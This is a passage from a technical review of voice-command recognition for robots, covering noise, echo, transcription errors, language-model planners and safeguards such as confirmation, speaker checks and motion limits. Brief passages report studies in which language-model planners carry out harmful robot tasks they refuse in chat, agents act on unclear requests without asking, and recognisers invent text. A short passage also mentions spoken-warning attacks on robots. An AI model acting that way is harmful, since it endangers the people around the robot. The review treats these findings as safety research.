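| Common Voice | 2.8% | 5.4% | 2.0% |

Without noise training, the best network got about one word in 37 wrong on clean speech and one in eight in noise. Noise training reduced errors in noise to about one word in 21, but it nearly doubled the error rate on Common Voice, from 2.8% to 5.4%.

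Baranger and Maison describe this as a loss of accuracy on unseen speakers. New voices alone cannot explain it, because the error rate fell on the Speech Commands test, whose speakers are also absent from the training set. Common Voice differs in other ways too, such as the microphones and the way people speak.

Replacing the spectrogram with features from HuBERT lowered the error rate on Common Voice to 2.0%. HuBERT is a large network that has already learned general patterns of speech from unlabelled recordings, so the command recogniser doesn't have to learn them all from one-second clips. But it has what Baranger and Maison call a "huge computational cost", so it is poorly suited to a small detector that runs all day on a battery.

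Accuracy on clean speech predicted accuracy in noise fairly well. It accounted for about 71% of the variation in noisy accuracy among variants trained on clean speech, and more than 87% among those trained with noise. Network size was a poor predictor, and some small networks beat larger ones even in noise.

### Familiar and unfamiliar noises

Baranger and Maison warn against testing a recogniser on the noises used to train it, because this makes the recogniser look better than it is. They report that, whatever the training condition, networks did best on the training noises, less well on new noises of similar kinds and worst on MUSAN. For spectrogram input and training with noise, the error rates were 4.8%, 5.5% and 6.1% respectively.

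The network trained on clean speech had an error rate of 15.0% on the new noises of similar kinds but only 12.5% on MUSAN. It had not encountered any of these noises in training, so its error rates show how hard each set is in itself, and MUSAN appears to be the easiest.

Noise training cut the best networks' errors by 64% on the training noises, 63% on similar new ones and 51% on MUSAN, which has a different kind of noise. Because the first two reductions are almost equal, the gap between 4.8% and 5.5% on those sets is probably due more to the new noises being harder than to their being unfamiliar.

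The averages over all 40 variants support the warning more strongly. Baranger and Maison use a measure they call "Fairness", which has nothing to do with equal treatment of different groups of people. It is the average gain in accuracy over clean training, with the changes on the clean and the difficult test set added together:

*F* = average of (change in clean accuracy + change in accuracy on the other set).

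Training with both groups of noises gave an *F* of 0.16 (16 percentage points) on the training noises and 0.15 on similar new ones, but only 0.01 on MUSAN. Training with only vehicle and motor sounds did better on MUSAN, at 0.05, while training with only explosions and gunshots gave slightly less than zero.

Their second measure, "Robustness", compares the gap between clean and difficult accuracy before and after the change in training:

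*R* = average of (old gap / new gap) − 1.

A network can score well on *R* by getting worse at clean speech, since that also narrows the gap. On Common Voice, training with vehicle and motor sounds produced an *R* of 30.41 even though *F* was −0.06. The high *R* could come from a few networks with almost no gap left, because dividing by a tiny gap gives a huge ratio. A robot builder should look at the error rates themselves.

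### What these results support for a robot

The study shows that a good score on clean clips is a poor guide to performance in noise, and that training with noise can improve performance in noise but harm it on another speech collection. It does not show how well a robot would obey "stop" from the people in that collection, because neither the TI set (only digits) nor the Common Voice set (only digits, "yes" and "no") includes a command that moves or stops a robot.

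The noisy Speech Commands tests include "stop", "go", "left" and "right", but Baranger and Maison give no error rates for individual words, so the averages could hide a poor result for "stop". The tests also don't measure false activations, since every clip contains a word. They use a single noise level, 5 dB, which is quieter than what a microphone beside a motor picks up.

### A drone's own rotors

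Rotor noise is an extreme case of motor noise. Lin, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Normalise or condition?*, wanted a tree-pruning drone to recognise spoken commands on board, so that "stop" would work without a radio link. On a small drone, the noise at the microphone is 20 to 60 dB louder than the voice of a person speaking a few metres away.

The training and test sets combined Speech Commands clips with real rotor recordings, each set using a different drone. The classes were ten commands, unknown words, and "silence", which meant rotor noise without speech. The commands were Warden's, but with "forward" and "backward" in place of "yes" and "no". The table shows the accuracy of one type of network.

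| Noise used in training | Clean speech | 5 dB | 0 dB | −10 dB | Rotor noise alone taken for a word |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 98.0% | 73.2% | 61.2% | 23.3% | 100% |
| General noise | 96.0% | 87.2% | 82.6% | 53.3% | 43.1% |
| Another drone's rotors | 96.7% | 92.8% | 89.6% | 69.9% | 3.6% |

The network with the best score on clean speech would be useless on a flying drone, because it classified every clip of plain rotor noise as a word. Its training examples of "silence" included nothing like a rotor. Training with general noise helped, but training with recordings from a different drone helped far more.

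At 5 dB, the clean-trained network got 26.8% of clips wrong, about twice the error rate of Baranger and Maison's best clean-trained network at the same nominal SNR. The comparison is rough because the networks and word lists differ, but SNR alone doesn't determine how hard a test is. Difficulty also depends on which frequencies the noise covers and whether it is steady.

Loudness can affect accuracy even if the SNR stays the same. When Lin and colleagues made the speech and noise together up to 20 dB louder or quieter, the accuracy of a smaller network at 0 dB SNR dropped from 86.3% to as low as 59.2%. A robot whose microphone gain differs from the one in training could therefore do much worse than its test results, although some ways of preparing the input avoid the problem.

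### Noise reduction that makes a robot less reliable

Lin and colleagues also ran the recogniser on 4.4 hours of continuous rotor noise without speech, and on continuous rotor noise with a command every three seconds. They compared several ways of handling the noise, and the clip test proved misleading.

One method estimates the steady noise at each frequency from the two seconds before the window and subtracts it from the spectrogram. On separate clips, this raised average accuracy over seven noise levels from 81.2% to 83.2%. But on continuous rotor noise, with a threshold of 0.7, it raised false activations from 0.8 to 7.7 an hour. According to Lin and colleagues, subtraction removes the loudness information that distinguishes a faint word from noise alone.

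A fair comparison holds both methods to the same false-activation rate. A tester who looked only at clips would have chosen the subtraction method, but limiting it to one false activation an hour requires a higher threshold, which makes it miss more commands. At 0 dB, it then detected 75.3% of them, against 84.2% for the plain spectrogram.

Keeping the original spectrogram and giving the network the noise estimate as a second input worked better. At an SNR of −10 dB and one false activation an hour, this version detected 59.7% of commands, eight percentage points more than with the spectrogram alone. It still missed about four in ten, which is far too many for a voice stop. The rotor recordings came from a collection in which human sounds had an SNR between −57 and −2.5 dB, so many real commands would be harder to detect than those at −10 dB.

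Methods that estimate the noise from the previous two seconds also do worse when the rotors speed up just before someone speaks, because the estimate is then out of date. Accuracy at 0 and −5 dB fell by 9 to 16 percentage points until the estimate caught up. A person is quite likely to shout "stop" just after a machine suddenly speeds up, so a test should include commands given then.

Low false activation rates on steady rotor noise also did not carry over to other sounds. Lin and colleagues tested their recogniser on two hours of recordings in which a loudspeaker played other sounds while the drone ran. Every version activated falsely 25 to 50 times an hour on sounds such as knocks, alarms and traffic, while the better versions did so about once an hour on rotor noise. Nearby speech triggered more than 100 activations an hour, though some of that speech contained command words. Adding everyday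 sounds and overlapping words to the training data roughly halved these rates.

### Robots that walk, roll or stand still

A builder cannot simply reuse the drone recordings for another machine. Shoda, Louhi Kasahara and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open-Set Ego-Noise Separation for Legged-Robot Audition* that a walking robot makes a short burst of noise across many frequencies each time a foot lands. The floor also vibrates and radiates sound, so the noise depends on the floor, the robot, its gait and the microphone's position. They conclude that one fixed, generic model of robot noise is inadequate. Their method removes the robot's noise so that the robot can hear sirens or screams, and they did not test spoken commands. Still, the same reasoning suggests that testing commands on a robot that walks on carpet and tiles requires noise recordings from both.

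The tester also has to record the robot while it is moving. In *Lend me an Ear*, Turcotte and Grondin (2026) mounted 16 microphones on a robot arm and found no motor noise in the recordings while the arm stood still. A voice test on a stationary arm would therefore leave out the motor noise that is present whenever someone needs to say "stop".

Factory noise adds to the robot's own noise. *Learning to Assemble the Soma Cube with Legal-Action Masked DQN* reports that the *Soma Cube* robot arm described earlier recognised "start" 94% of the time in manufacturing noise. The signal-to-noise ratio was 10 to 15 dB, which means the speech had 10 to 32 times the power of the noise. The result is weak evidence of how well the arm would recognise a worker calling from behind a running drill, where the noise may be as strong as the speech or stronger.

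### Distance and echo

Without reflections, doubling the distance from the speaker to the microphone lowers the speech level by 6 dB. If someone moves from half a metre away to four metres and the noise stays the same, the SNR drops by 18 dB. A recogniser tested at 5 dB would then have to work at −13 dB.

Indoors, the walls, floor and furniture also reflect the voice, and the reflections reach the microphone slightly later than the direct sound. In "stop", the hiss of the "s" can continue into the brief silence before the "t", and the vowel can still be heard after the lips close for the "p". Reducing background noise does not remove this interference, because it comes from the speech itself.

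Testers can add echo to clean speech if they know the room's impulse response, the sound that reaches the microphone after a very short click. This sound is the click followed by weaker, delayed copies. Software makes the same copies of the speech and adds them together, an operation called convolution. Noise also echoes, so the tester treats it in the same way before measuring the SNR.

Saini and colleagues recorded 15 people reading sentences and simulated how the recordings would sound in 14 furnished rooms. They tested systems that transcribe free speech, so the error rates should be higher than for a list of ten commands. The table shows the share of words that the 15 leading systems got wrong.

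| Condition | Average | Best system | Worst system |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Close to the microphone, no echo | 4.4% | 3.8% | 5.4% |
| In a room, at least 14 dB | 10.1% | 6.7% | 15.1% |
| In a room, 8 to 12 dB | 20.5% | 13.9% | 29.5% |
| In a room, 6 dB or less | 41.3% | 28.4% | 57.0% |

The systems were almost equally good when the speaker was close to the microphone, but in the noisiest rooms the worst made twice as many errors as the best. A developer who compared them only on close speech would have little idea which to put on a robot. The average error rate rose by another 1.3 to 2.7 percentage points when the speaker moved around.

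Some small versions of Whisper produced more wrong words than the speakers had said, with error rates of 117% and 137% at the lowest SNRs. They invented phrases when the audio contained only noise or very faint speech. A robot that looks for commands in such a transcript could act on a word nobody said.

Simulation seems good enough for this kind of test. In one office laboratory with three different wall treatments and furnishings, error rates with measured and simulated echoes differed by an average of 1.7 percentage points. But this was only one site, and most of the researchers work for Treble Technologies, which makes room-simulation software. Measuring a few impulse responses where the robot will work is a sensible check.

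A robot can sometimes reduce the distance between its microphones and the person speaking. Turcotte and Grondin's robot arm turns towards the speaker, finds the face with a camera and moves some of its microphones closer. Their experiments suggest that this lowers the word error rate compared with fixed microphones. It could help with a long instruction, but a robot should be able to hear "stop" without moving its arm closer first.

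### Small trials in real rooms

*Marvin* (Eirale, Martini and colleagues, 2021) describes an early real-room test of a wheeled home robot, which the researchers designed to assist older people and people with reduced mobility. The robot waits for its name and then transcribes the command. The researchers gave it 20 commands in each of three settings.

| Setting | Name detected | Command understood |
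|---|---:|---:|
| Quiet | 100% | 100% |
| People talking | 95% | 84.21% |
| Echo | 95% | 94.74% |

With 20 trials, every success rate should be a multiple of 5%, but the reported rates are 84.21% with people talking and 94.74% with echo. These match 16 and 18 out of 19. Probably the robot missed its name once in each setting and the researchers counted only the 19 commands that followed a successful detection. A user would count all 20, so the success rates would be 80% (16 of 20) with people talking and 90% (18 of 20) with echo.

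Even the drop from 20 to 16 successes could be chance. If the talking made no difference, all four failures would still fall in the same setting about 11% of the time. The trial suggests that background conversation is a problem, but it cannot show how large the problem is or whether it is worse than echo.

A more recent test found that noise had almost no effect. *Human-robot conversation with multiple participants in noisy public spaces* (2026) describes robots at the 2025 World Expo in Osaka. In a laboratory test before the Expo, one person spoke to a robot from about a metre away. In the transcript, 6.71% of characters were wrong, both when the robot stood still and when it rotated back and forth. Playing loud background noise through speakers raised this only to 7.18%, less than the 7.87% for a hand-held microphone with no robot.

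The test shows that noise need not be a serious problem for every robot, so a builder should measure it before spending months on noise reduction. Robot motion and noise still matter, however. A slowly turning robot makes far less noise than a drone, and the test distance was only a metre. The test also used only one speaker, so the small differences may be due to chance, as the poor result for the hand-held microphone suggests.

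### Raised voices

People automatically speak louder, raise their pitch and lengthen their vowels when they talk in noise, which is known as the Lombard effect. Clips recorded in a quiet room lack these changes, even if a tester adds noise later.

Ma, Petridis and Pantic (2019), in *Investigating the Lombard Effect Influence on End-to-End Audio-Visual Speech Recognition*, measured how the way people speak in noise affects recognition. They used recordings of 54 people reading six-word sentences. Each person read half the sentences in quiet and half while hearing 80 dB noise through headphones. The microphone recorded only the voice, so the researchers could add the same noise to both kinds of speech.

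Researchers trained a network on ordinary speech mixed with noise. Testing it on ordinary speech overestimated how well it recognised raised voices at SNRs above about −3 dB, and underestimated this at lower SNRs, where the network recognised raised voices better than ordinary ones. The same reversal appeared after the researchers turned the raised voices down to the level of ordinary speech, so loudness was not the only reason for it.

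If this holds for single commands, a mixed test at 5 dB will probably overstate how well a household robot performs. The drone's results at −10 dB might slightly understate its performance, since Lin and colleagues used ordinary speech. But people raise their voices in response to the noise they hear. Someone standing several metres from a drone hears much less noise than the microphone next to the rotors picks up, and may not speak up enough to help.

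Recording people while they hear noise through headphones is an established method. *Deep Speech* (2014) describes using it to collect training data for a speech recogniser, and *AVSRBench* (2026), a set of tests for systems that combine sound and lip-reading, includes speech recorded this way. Testers can play the robot's own noise through the headphones, at the level a user would hear, while volunteers say "stop". They can then mix the voices with noise recorded through the robot's microphone.

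## What changes when a language model interprets the command?

A recogniser with a fixed list of commands can label a sound "unknown word", and the robot then does nothing. When a robot transcribes free speech and a language model plans from the text, the recogniser has no such label. It can return any sentence, and because it favours words that commonly occur together, its mistakes often read like normal requests.

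*When Robots Get Chatty* (2024) describes a chain of this kind on a robot called NICOL. A small version of Whisper runs on a local computer and takes 230 to 500 milliseconds to transcribe a recording. The text then goes to a language model that manages the conversation and the robot's actions.

Suppose someone asks a kitchen robot to put the pan on the burner, but the recogniser gets one consonant wrong and writes "can". The robot could pick up either object. If the can on the counter holds compressed air, it may burst when it gets hot. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) tests robots on five unsafe tasks, one of which is "Put the can on the burner" with a can of compressed air. The robot can't tell from the wording alone that the request is dangerous or that the user said something else.

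A robot with a fixed vocabulary could make the same mistake only if both words were on its list, where the builder could notice that they sound alike. If the robot accepts free speech, the builder would have to think of every such pair in advance.

A one-word error may also have caused the Lynk & Co headlight accident. According to a later account from Internet Info Agency (2026), the car took "turn off all reading lights" as "turn off all vehicle lights". The account doesn't mention a language model. It quotes the commands in English, but the driver presumably spoke Chinese, so the quotes don't show whether the two phrases sounded alike.

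### Recognisers that invent text

Pekarek Rosin, Gachot and colleagues (2025), in *Talking to Robots*, ran four speech recognisers on eight public collections of recordings to see which would suit a robot. They measured the word error rate,

WER = (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*,

where *S* is the number of words the recogniser replaced, *D* the number it left out, *I* the number it added and *N* the number the person said. The table shows four of the eight collections.

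| Recogniser | Accented speakers reading aloud | TED talks | People with dementia and a comparison group | Children with a cleft lip and palate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Whisper-large v3 | 5.4% | 10.6% | 33.0% | 297% |
| CrisperWhisper | 6.1% | 7.6% | 57.8% | 251% |
| Canary-1B | 2.9% | 6.3% | 32.9% | 668% |
| Parakeet-TDT-1.1B | 3.2% | 6.6% | 37.1% | 170% |

The recognisers score similarly on standard benchmarks, but those scores are a poor guide to how well they recognise difficult speech. Canary and Parakeet are almost equal on TED talks, yet Canary's error rate on the children's recordings is about four times Parakeet's. CrisperWhisper does better than Whisper on the talks but much worse on the dementia recordings.

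Word error rates above 100% come from added words. If a child says "ball" and the recogniser writes "thank you for watching", it has replaced one word and added three, for a rate of 400%. Pekarek Rosin and colleagues found that invented text usually caused the highest rates, especially in one-word clips. They point out that this is a particular problem for robots because spoken commands are short and many users are older or have impaired speech.

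A recogniser can have an error rate of 300% even if it gets most clips right. This would happen if it transcribed 95 of 100 one-word clips correctly and wrote 60 wrong words for each of the other five. A robot builder also needs to know the share of clips with any error and the share in which the wrong text contains something the robot could do, but the paper gives neither figure. For some clips, the recognisers picked the wrong language, most often Arabic or Korean, and returned random characters. Those are easy for a program to reject, but an invented English sentence isn't.

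The children's recordings are also an extreme case. They come from speech therapy and include separate syllables, which a recogniser built to transcribe words will inevitably get wrong. It should do much better with an adult who says "stop" clearly.

The researchers recommend Parakeet or Canary for robots, if they are fast enough. Parakeet is the better choice for short commands from people with impaired speech. Its error rate averaged 86% across the collections of such speech, compared with 258% for Canary, but even 86% is far too high for a robot that acts on the text.

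### Does the language model catch the error?

Transcription errors can lead language models used as planners to accept and carry out harmful instructions, even though developers train many language models to refuse harmful requests. Jia and Lemon (2026) found this in *When Robots Mishear Us* by simulating transcription errors and combining them with SafeAgentBench and POEX, two existing safety benchmarks for AI that controls robots. Some errors left the structure of the instruction intact but made it ambiguous in a harmful way.

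One possible reason is that an error can remove the word that would have led to a refusal. For example, a model might refuse a command to put a fork in the toaster. If the transcript has "folk" instead of "fork", the command is still to put something in the toaster, and a model that uses the camera image to guess the object might choose the fork.

Simulated errors show what can happen after a transcription error but not how often recognisers make such errors. A builder needs both figures. Suppose the recogniser gets an important word wrong in 2% of requests, one in 20 of those errors makes the request dangerous, and the planner carries out half of the dangerous ones. The robot then does something dangerous in

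0.02 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.0005

of all requests, or one in 2,000. With 20 requests a day, that is once every 100 days. These numbers are invented, but they show that a rare kind of error can still matter in a robot that people use every day.

Another program, or the language model itself, could correct the transcript before planning. This should work when the error makes the command nonsensical. For example, a corrector might restore "fork" in "Put the folk in the toaster", giving the planner the word it needs to refuse the command. But it would have no reason to change "Put the can on the burner", because that command makes sense. Correction can also add errors by replacing an unusual word that the user really said with a more likely one.

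A planner may act on a dangerous request even if the transcript is correct. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* compares how often models refuse five tasks when they answer in text, control a simulated robot, or control a real two-armed robot. The tasks include putting a screwdriver into a toaster and pouring ammonia and bleach into the same cup. The paper concludes that refusals in chat do not carry over to robot control. A builder who has seen a model refuse such a request in chat therefore still has to test that request on the robot.

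Telling the model to be more sceptical of spoken warnings can also make it respond less often to real hazards. In *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-Controlled Robots*, Steinberg and Gal (2026) tested seven prompts on four models, and every prompt that made the models ignore suspect stop warnings more often had this effect.

### What a correct transcript leaves out

A transcript can contain every word and still lose information the robot needs. A recogniser might write "yes" for a firm answer that gives permission, a hesitant one that may mean the person is still thinking, and a rising one that may only mean they have heard their name.

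*Towards the Vision-Sound-Language-Action Paradigm* (Nie, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes HEAR, a system that controls a robot arm using sound as well as camera images. The paper compares HEAR with several other systems on seven simulated tasks, two of which involve speech. In "Check Yes", the robot must respond to the way someone speaks, and in "Interrupt", someone interrupts the robot by voice. Some of the comparison systems received a transcript along with the written instruction, but the transcript preserves only the words, not the intonation or any other sound.

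HEAR succeeded in 81% of trials across the seven tasks and did better than the systems given transcripts. This supports giving the robot the sound itself, but it doesn't show how much intonation helped, because five of the seven tasks involve sounds such as alarms and boiling water, which a transcript cannot represent. Almost one trial in five failed, so HEAR is not a substitute for a reliable voice stop.

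The experiments also pointed to a delay unrelated to transcription. Large models are too slow to direct every small movement, so they often plan a short sequence that the robot completes before receiving a new one. On the real arm that Nie and colleagues used, each sequence lasted about 2.1 seconds, and other delays brought the total to about 2.3 seconds, during which new sounds could not change the motion.

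If such a system were the only way to stop an arm moving at 0.25 metres a second, the arm could travel another

0.25 × 2.3 = 0.58 m

after the word. If the word came at a random moment in the sequence, the average wait would be about 1.25 seconds (half of 2.1, plus 0.2), and the arm would travel about 31 cm. HEAR has a memory that keeps brief sounds available until the next decision, so the robot is less likely to miss the word. It does not make the robot react in the middle of a sequence, and the researchers did not design it to.

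The same delay affects people who correct themselves. If someone says "give me the knife, no, the spoon", the robot may already be reaching for the knife. Latif and colleagues say that acting before a correction is among the main risks of conversational voice systems. Fixed commands are so short that people have little time to change their minds halfway through.

Some language models process audio directly, without a transcript. *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (2026) tested 28 such systems on decisions that should depend on the speaker's voice as well as the words. Eighteen of them acted unsafely less often than a system that worked from words alone, and one did so more often. The pooled reduction was 17 percentage points. The systems also acted unsafely 12 percentage points less often when they used the audio than when they worked from their own transcripts, and they did not take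 more needless precautions.

The four leading systems still acted unsafely about 15 percentage points more often than human volunteers in the same cases, although the conditions for people and machines were not identical. The most dangerous failure was confidently following the words of a command when the speaker's voice gave a reason not to.

### Fixed or open vocabulary?

The main advantage of a fixed vocabulary is that a tester can check every word. With ten commands, the tester can set a limit on how often each of the 90 possible substitutions may happen, then measure how often it does. The test is still exhaustive only for the words, because it can't cover every voice, room and noise.

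Testing every request isn't feasible with an open vocabulary. A robot that can do 20 things with 50 objects in ten places has 10,000 possible requests, not counting different phrasings. At 299 trials each, that would take almost three million trials. The tester has to choose a sample, and a random sample may contain very few requests in which one wrong word would be dangerous.

*When Does an ASR Error Matter?* (2026) offers a way to look for the words that matter. It deals with voice software that operates other programs, but the method would also suit a robot. The tester takes a correct transcript, changes one word according to its role in the request, and checks whether the resulting action is still right. On a robot, the roles might be the object, the place, the number and the word "not". For each role, the loss in accuracy is

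*L* = (*H* − *R*) / *n*,

where *n* is the number of requests, *H* is the number that were right before the change and wrong after it, and *R* is the number that were wrong before and right after. If changing the object in 200 requests turned 40 right actions into wrong ones and put four wrong ones right, the loss would be 36 / 200, or 18%.

For safety, *H* is more useful than *L*, because four lucky corrections don't make up for one case in which the robot picks up a knife. The tester should also look at what the robot did in each of the 40 cases. The method covers only requests in which a single word can be changed clearly for every role, which was 210 of 594 in the study. It also doesn't cover invented sentences, which differ from the original in far more than one word.

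An open vocabulary has advantages. A language model uses the whole sentence, so it can usually distinguish "don't go" from "go", which keyword spotting cannot do. Users also don't need to remember exact commands. If someone forgets the command "reverse" and says "back up a bit", a fixed-vocabulary robot won't respond, but a language model will probably interpret the phrase correctly. It can also interpret "the blue cup behind the kettle", which no reasonable list of commands would include.

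A language model can also ask what the user meant, as Xiao and Cossovich's arm does with "Bring that", but models don't always ask when they should. *LPS-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents that operate computers, found that the agents often filled in missing details of an unclear request instead of asking. On one set of unclear requests with no malicious intent, an average of only 7.35% of completed runs were safe across models. The tasks were designed to contain hazards, so this result doesn't measure how often agents fail in everyday use, and newer models may do better. *CATWAY* (2026) cites similar evidence from robotics that models that turn images and instructions into movements tend to act even on impossible requests.

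Asking too often is also a problem. *CATWAY* also cites a user study in which people preferred a robot that tried something to one that refused. A builder who wants satisfied users might therefore set the robot to guess too readily. The thresholds described earlier would guard against this because they weigh the harm of a wrong action against the trouble of answering a question. According to *CATWAY*, existing robot systems that choose between acting, asking and refusing do not link their thresholds to these consequences.

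The planner also needs some sign that a question is necessary. "Put the can on the burner" is a clear instruction, so nothing in the text alone signals a problem. The recogniser may have given "can" a score of 0.52 and "pan" a score of 0.48, but the planner can't see how close they were if it receives only the best transcript. tianpan.co's *Your Voice Agent Trusts Every Transcription Error as Fact* (2026), a blog post, notes that most recognition services can return several candidate transcripts and a score for each word. If the planner received both candidates, it could ask "The frying pan or the spray can?", which is better than repeating two words that sound alike. The robot still won't ask if the recogniser is confident in the wrong word, for example if it gives "can" a score of 0.99.

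The choice therefore depends on what the robot has to do. A wheelchair that only needs to stop, turn and move forwards or backwards gains little from free speech, and its builder would no longer be able to test every command. Free speech makes more sense for an arm that fetches whatever the user names, because a fixed list of commands would be very long and include many similar words. The same robot can use both designs. Xiao and Cossovich's program treats the language model's output as a proposal to check, while a separate detector listens for "stop".

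## Which safeguards limit the harm of a misheard command?

Most safeguards reduce one kind of error by increasing another. A check that keeps a robot arm from starting by accident also rejects some real commands and takes time. The missed commands and delay are usually acceptable for "go" but not for "stop", so a builder should choose safeguards for each command separately.

| Safeguard | What it reduces | What it worsens |
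|---|---|---|
| High threshold for "go" | False starts | Missed starts |
| Low threshold for "stop" | Missed stops | False stops |
| Second check on each detection | False activations | Missed commands, delay |
| Spoken confirmation | False starts, substitutions | Missed commands, delay |
| Speaker check | Obeying bystanders | Missed commands from the user |
| Limits on speed, force and distance | Harm from any error | Time and number of commands per task |

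Separate thresholds are easy to add, and the builder can set them according to how bad each of the two errors is, as described earlier. But adjusting a threshold makes one error rarer only by making the other more common. To reduce both, the robot needs more information about the command. Another option is to limit the damage the robot can do.

### A second check on each detection

A small network can listen all the time while a larger one checks whatever it detects, as on the iPhone. Suppose the small network catches 95% of "go" commands and makes ten false detections an hour. If the larger one rejects 90% of the false detections and 3% of the real commands it checks, the robot makes one false start an hour and responds to 92% of the commands (0.95 × 0.97).

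In 2023, Saidutta and colleagues got a similar effect inside a single network with the method described earlier, which they call successive refinement. Three small branches share the rest of the network, and the software multiplies their outputs:

P(command *n*) = P(speech) × P(command-like, if speech) × P(command *n*, if command-like).

A slammed door should score low on the first factor, and an ordinary word such as "bird" should score low on the second. In the smallest network with 35 command words, false activations fell from 13.49% to 1.61% of non-command clips, while accuracy fell from 90.17% to 89.65%.

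Multiplying the branch scores can also lower the scores of real commands. If each of the three branches gives a mumbled "stop" a score of 0.9, the product is 0.73, and a robot with a threshold of 0.8 would ignore the command. The paper reports accuracy and false activations but no separate rate of missed commands, so a builder who adopts the method has to measure that rate and set the thresholds again.

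For "stop", the robot can act first and check afterwards. It could slow down as soon as the small network detects a possible "stop", then halt if the larger network also detects it. A false detection would cause only a brief slowdown.

### Asking before acting

Suppose a user says "start" to a robot arm 20 times a week, and the recogniser misses 5% of the words it should recognise. Nearby conversation sets the arm moving another ten times a week. The builder then makes the robot ask "Start?" and move only if it hears "yes" within three seconds. In half of the false cases, someone in the conversation happens to say "yes", so confirmation cuts false starts from ten to five a week. It also raises the share of missed starts from 5% to 9.75%, because the recogniser now has to catch two words (1 − 0.95²).

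The table compares this with the same safeguard on "stop", using the same invented rates. As before, a wrong start has a weight of 20, a missed stop has 100, and a false stop or a missed start has 1. Each question has a weight of 0.3. There are 29 questions a week, 19 after real commands and 10 after false activations.

| Command | Weekly cost without confirmation | Weekly cost with confirmation |
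|---|---|---|
| "Go" | 10 × 20 + 1 × 1 = 201 | 5 × 20 + 1.95 × 1 + 29 × 0.3 = 110.7 |
| "Stop" | 10 × 1 + 1 × 100 = 110 | 5 × 1 + 1.95 × 100 + 29 × 0.3 = 208.7 |

Asking for confirmation nearly halves the harm from errors with "go" but nearly doubles it with "stop". The table also leaves out the delay confirmation adds before the arm stops. If the question takes 0.7 seconds, the user takes 0.8 seconds to react, and saying and recognising "yes" takes 0.5 seconds, the arm keeps moving for two extra seconds and travels 50 cm at 0.25 metres a second.

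How the user confirms a command also matters. People often say "yes" in conversation, and the library robot described earlier had trouble telling it from "no". A phrase that people rarely say by chance, such as "confirm start", should block more than half of the false starts. A button would block nearly all of them, if the user can press one.

### Checking who is speaking

A speaker check compares a voice with recordings of the authorised user and lets a command through only if the two are similar enough. This can prevent a robot from obeying a visitor, or an actor on television who says "go". It does not detect whether the user was talking to the robot, so "let's go" said to a friend would still pass. A good recording or clone of the user's voice might also pass.

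The speaker check also adds misses. If the recogniser misses 5% of the user's commands and the check wrongly rejects 4% of the rest, 8.8% fail in total. The failures are likely to cluster on days when the user is hoarse or tired. Fear changes a voice too, so a speaker check on "stop" would be most likely to fail in an emergency.

A robot should obey "stop" from anyone, even if it accepts other commands only from certain people. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), contains a similar exception. If a machine has several control positions, using one must prevent use of the others, except for stop controls and emergency stops.

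### Limits on speed, force and distance

Limiting a robot's speed and force reduces the harm it can do, whatever the recogniser gets wrong. These limits also help when the user gives the wrong command, which no recogniser can detect. The Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to remove or reduce hazards through design measures such as these before relying on protective devices, and allows them to rely on warnings only for the risks that remain.

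*A Model for Mediating Multi-Modal Human Intent into Safe Maneuvers for UAVs* (Nelson, Alrajeh and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone that limits how far it moves on each spoken command. "Go right" moves it at most one metre, and "go up" raises it at most half a metre. Before the drone moves, a program checks the planned path against the terrain and the positions of other drones. If the path is unsafe, the program shortens it until it is safe, or rejects the request. The checks continue during the flight, and the drone hovers if one fails.

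With these limits, a drone that mistakes "left" for "right" ends up at most a metre to the wrong side. Repeated errors can still add up, because the drone must stay within five metres of an anchor point, but that point moves with every new command. Ten false "go right" commands could take the drone ten metres. Short steps also require more commands. Flying five metres sideways takes five, and if each has a 5% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is 23%.

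The design is less suitable for "stop" because the recogniser produces its final result only once it detects silence, which might come late in steady background noise. The software already produces partial results while someone is speaking, and acting on those would be faster for this word. Nelson and colleagues tried the system only in a laboratory with a simulated drone, and they give no error rates for speech.

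A force limit works without speech recognition. The robot arm in *Learning to Assemble the Soma Cube with Legal-Action Masked DQN* halts when it measures an external force above 5 newtons, roughly the weight of half a litre of water. However, this safeguard acts only after the arm touches something. Xiao and Cossovich also point out that such protections don't account for what the user wants. For example, an arm can stay within every limit while gently bringing a cup to the mouth of someone who has changed their mind.

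### VoiceGuard: a separate path for "stop"

VoiceGuard, Xiao and Cossovich's wheelchair-mounted arm described earlier, combines several of these safeguards. Its detectors for the wake phrase and "stop" run on a laptop, and speech leaves the device only after the wake phrase, which protects the privacy of other conversations.

The language model turns a request into a packet with six fields. For "bring the cup up so I can drink", these include the target (the cup), the destination (the user's mouth) and the program that will carry out the movement. The packet also includes a transcript, so someone can later find out why the arm acted as it did. A rule-based program then applies five checks in order.

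| Check | Example of a request that fails |
|---|---|
| The function and fields match a fixed list | A function that the arm doesn't have |
| The target and destination are present and clear | "Bring that" |
| The arm has a trained program for the task, and the task is authorised | Fetching an object it never learned to fetch |
| The controller is ready, the target is visible and no interruption is active | A cup outside the camera's view |
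| Step size, speed and reach are within limits | A cup too far away |

If the target or destination is missing or unclear, the arm asks a question. If any other check fails, it rejects the request without moving. The check for interruptions also helps when the user says "stop" while the language model is still working on an earlier request. The finished packet may arrive a second later, and without this check it could set the arm moving again.

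A second AI model produces the movement from camera images and an instruction. It never receives the user's own words, because the system converts each accepted packet into the fixed instruction that the model learned from 50 demonstrations of that task. People can therefore phrase requests freely, but the arm can do only a few things. The tests covered four supported requests, which a system can confuse in only 12 ways, so a tester could measure each one.

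The five checks cannot detect a valid command that nobody intended to give. Suppose a caregiver says "I'll bring the cup over" while the connection is open, and the language model interprets this as a command. If the cup is in view and within reach, the packet passes all five checks.

Xiao and Cossovich tested the system on 60 utterances. Forty were phrasings of requests it supports, ten for each request, and 20 were ambiguous or not meant for the arm. It responded correctly to 55. The 95% upper bound on the error rate would be about 17% even if the trials were independent, but they were not, because the first author spoke all of them. Xiao and Cossovich do not report what kind of errors the other five were. An unnecessary question would be harmless, but if all five were movements in response to remarks meant for someone else, the arm would have obeyed a quarter of the 20 utterances it should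 have questioned or ignored.

The arm completed 16 of 20 deliveries. Most of the failures were missed grasps, and success varied with the lighting and background, so a delivery can fail even when the request is understood perfectly.

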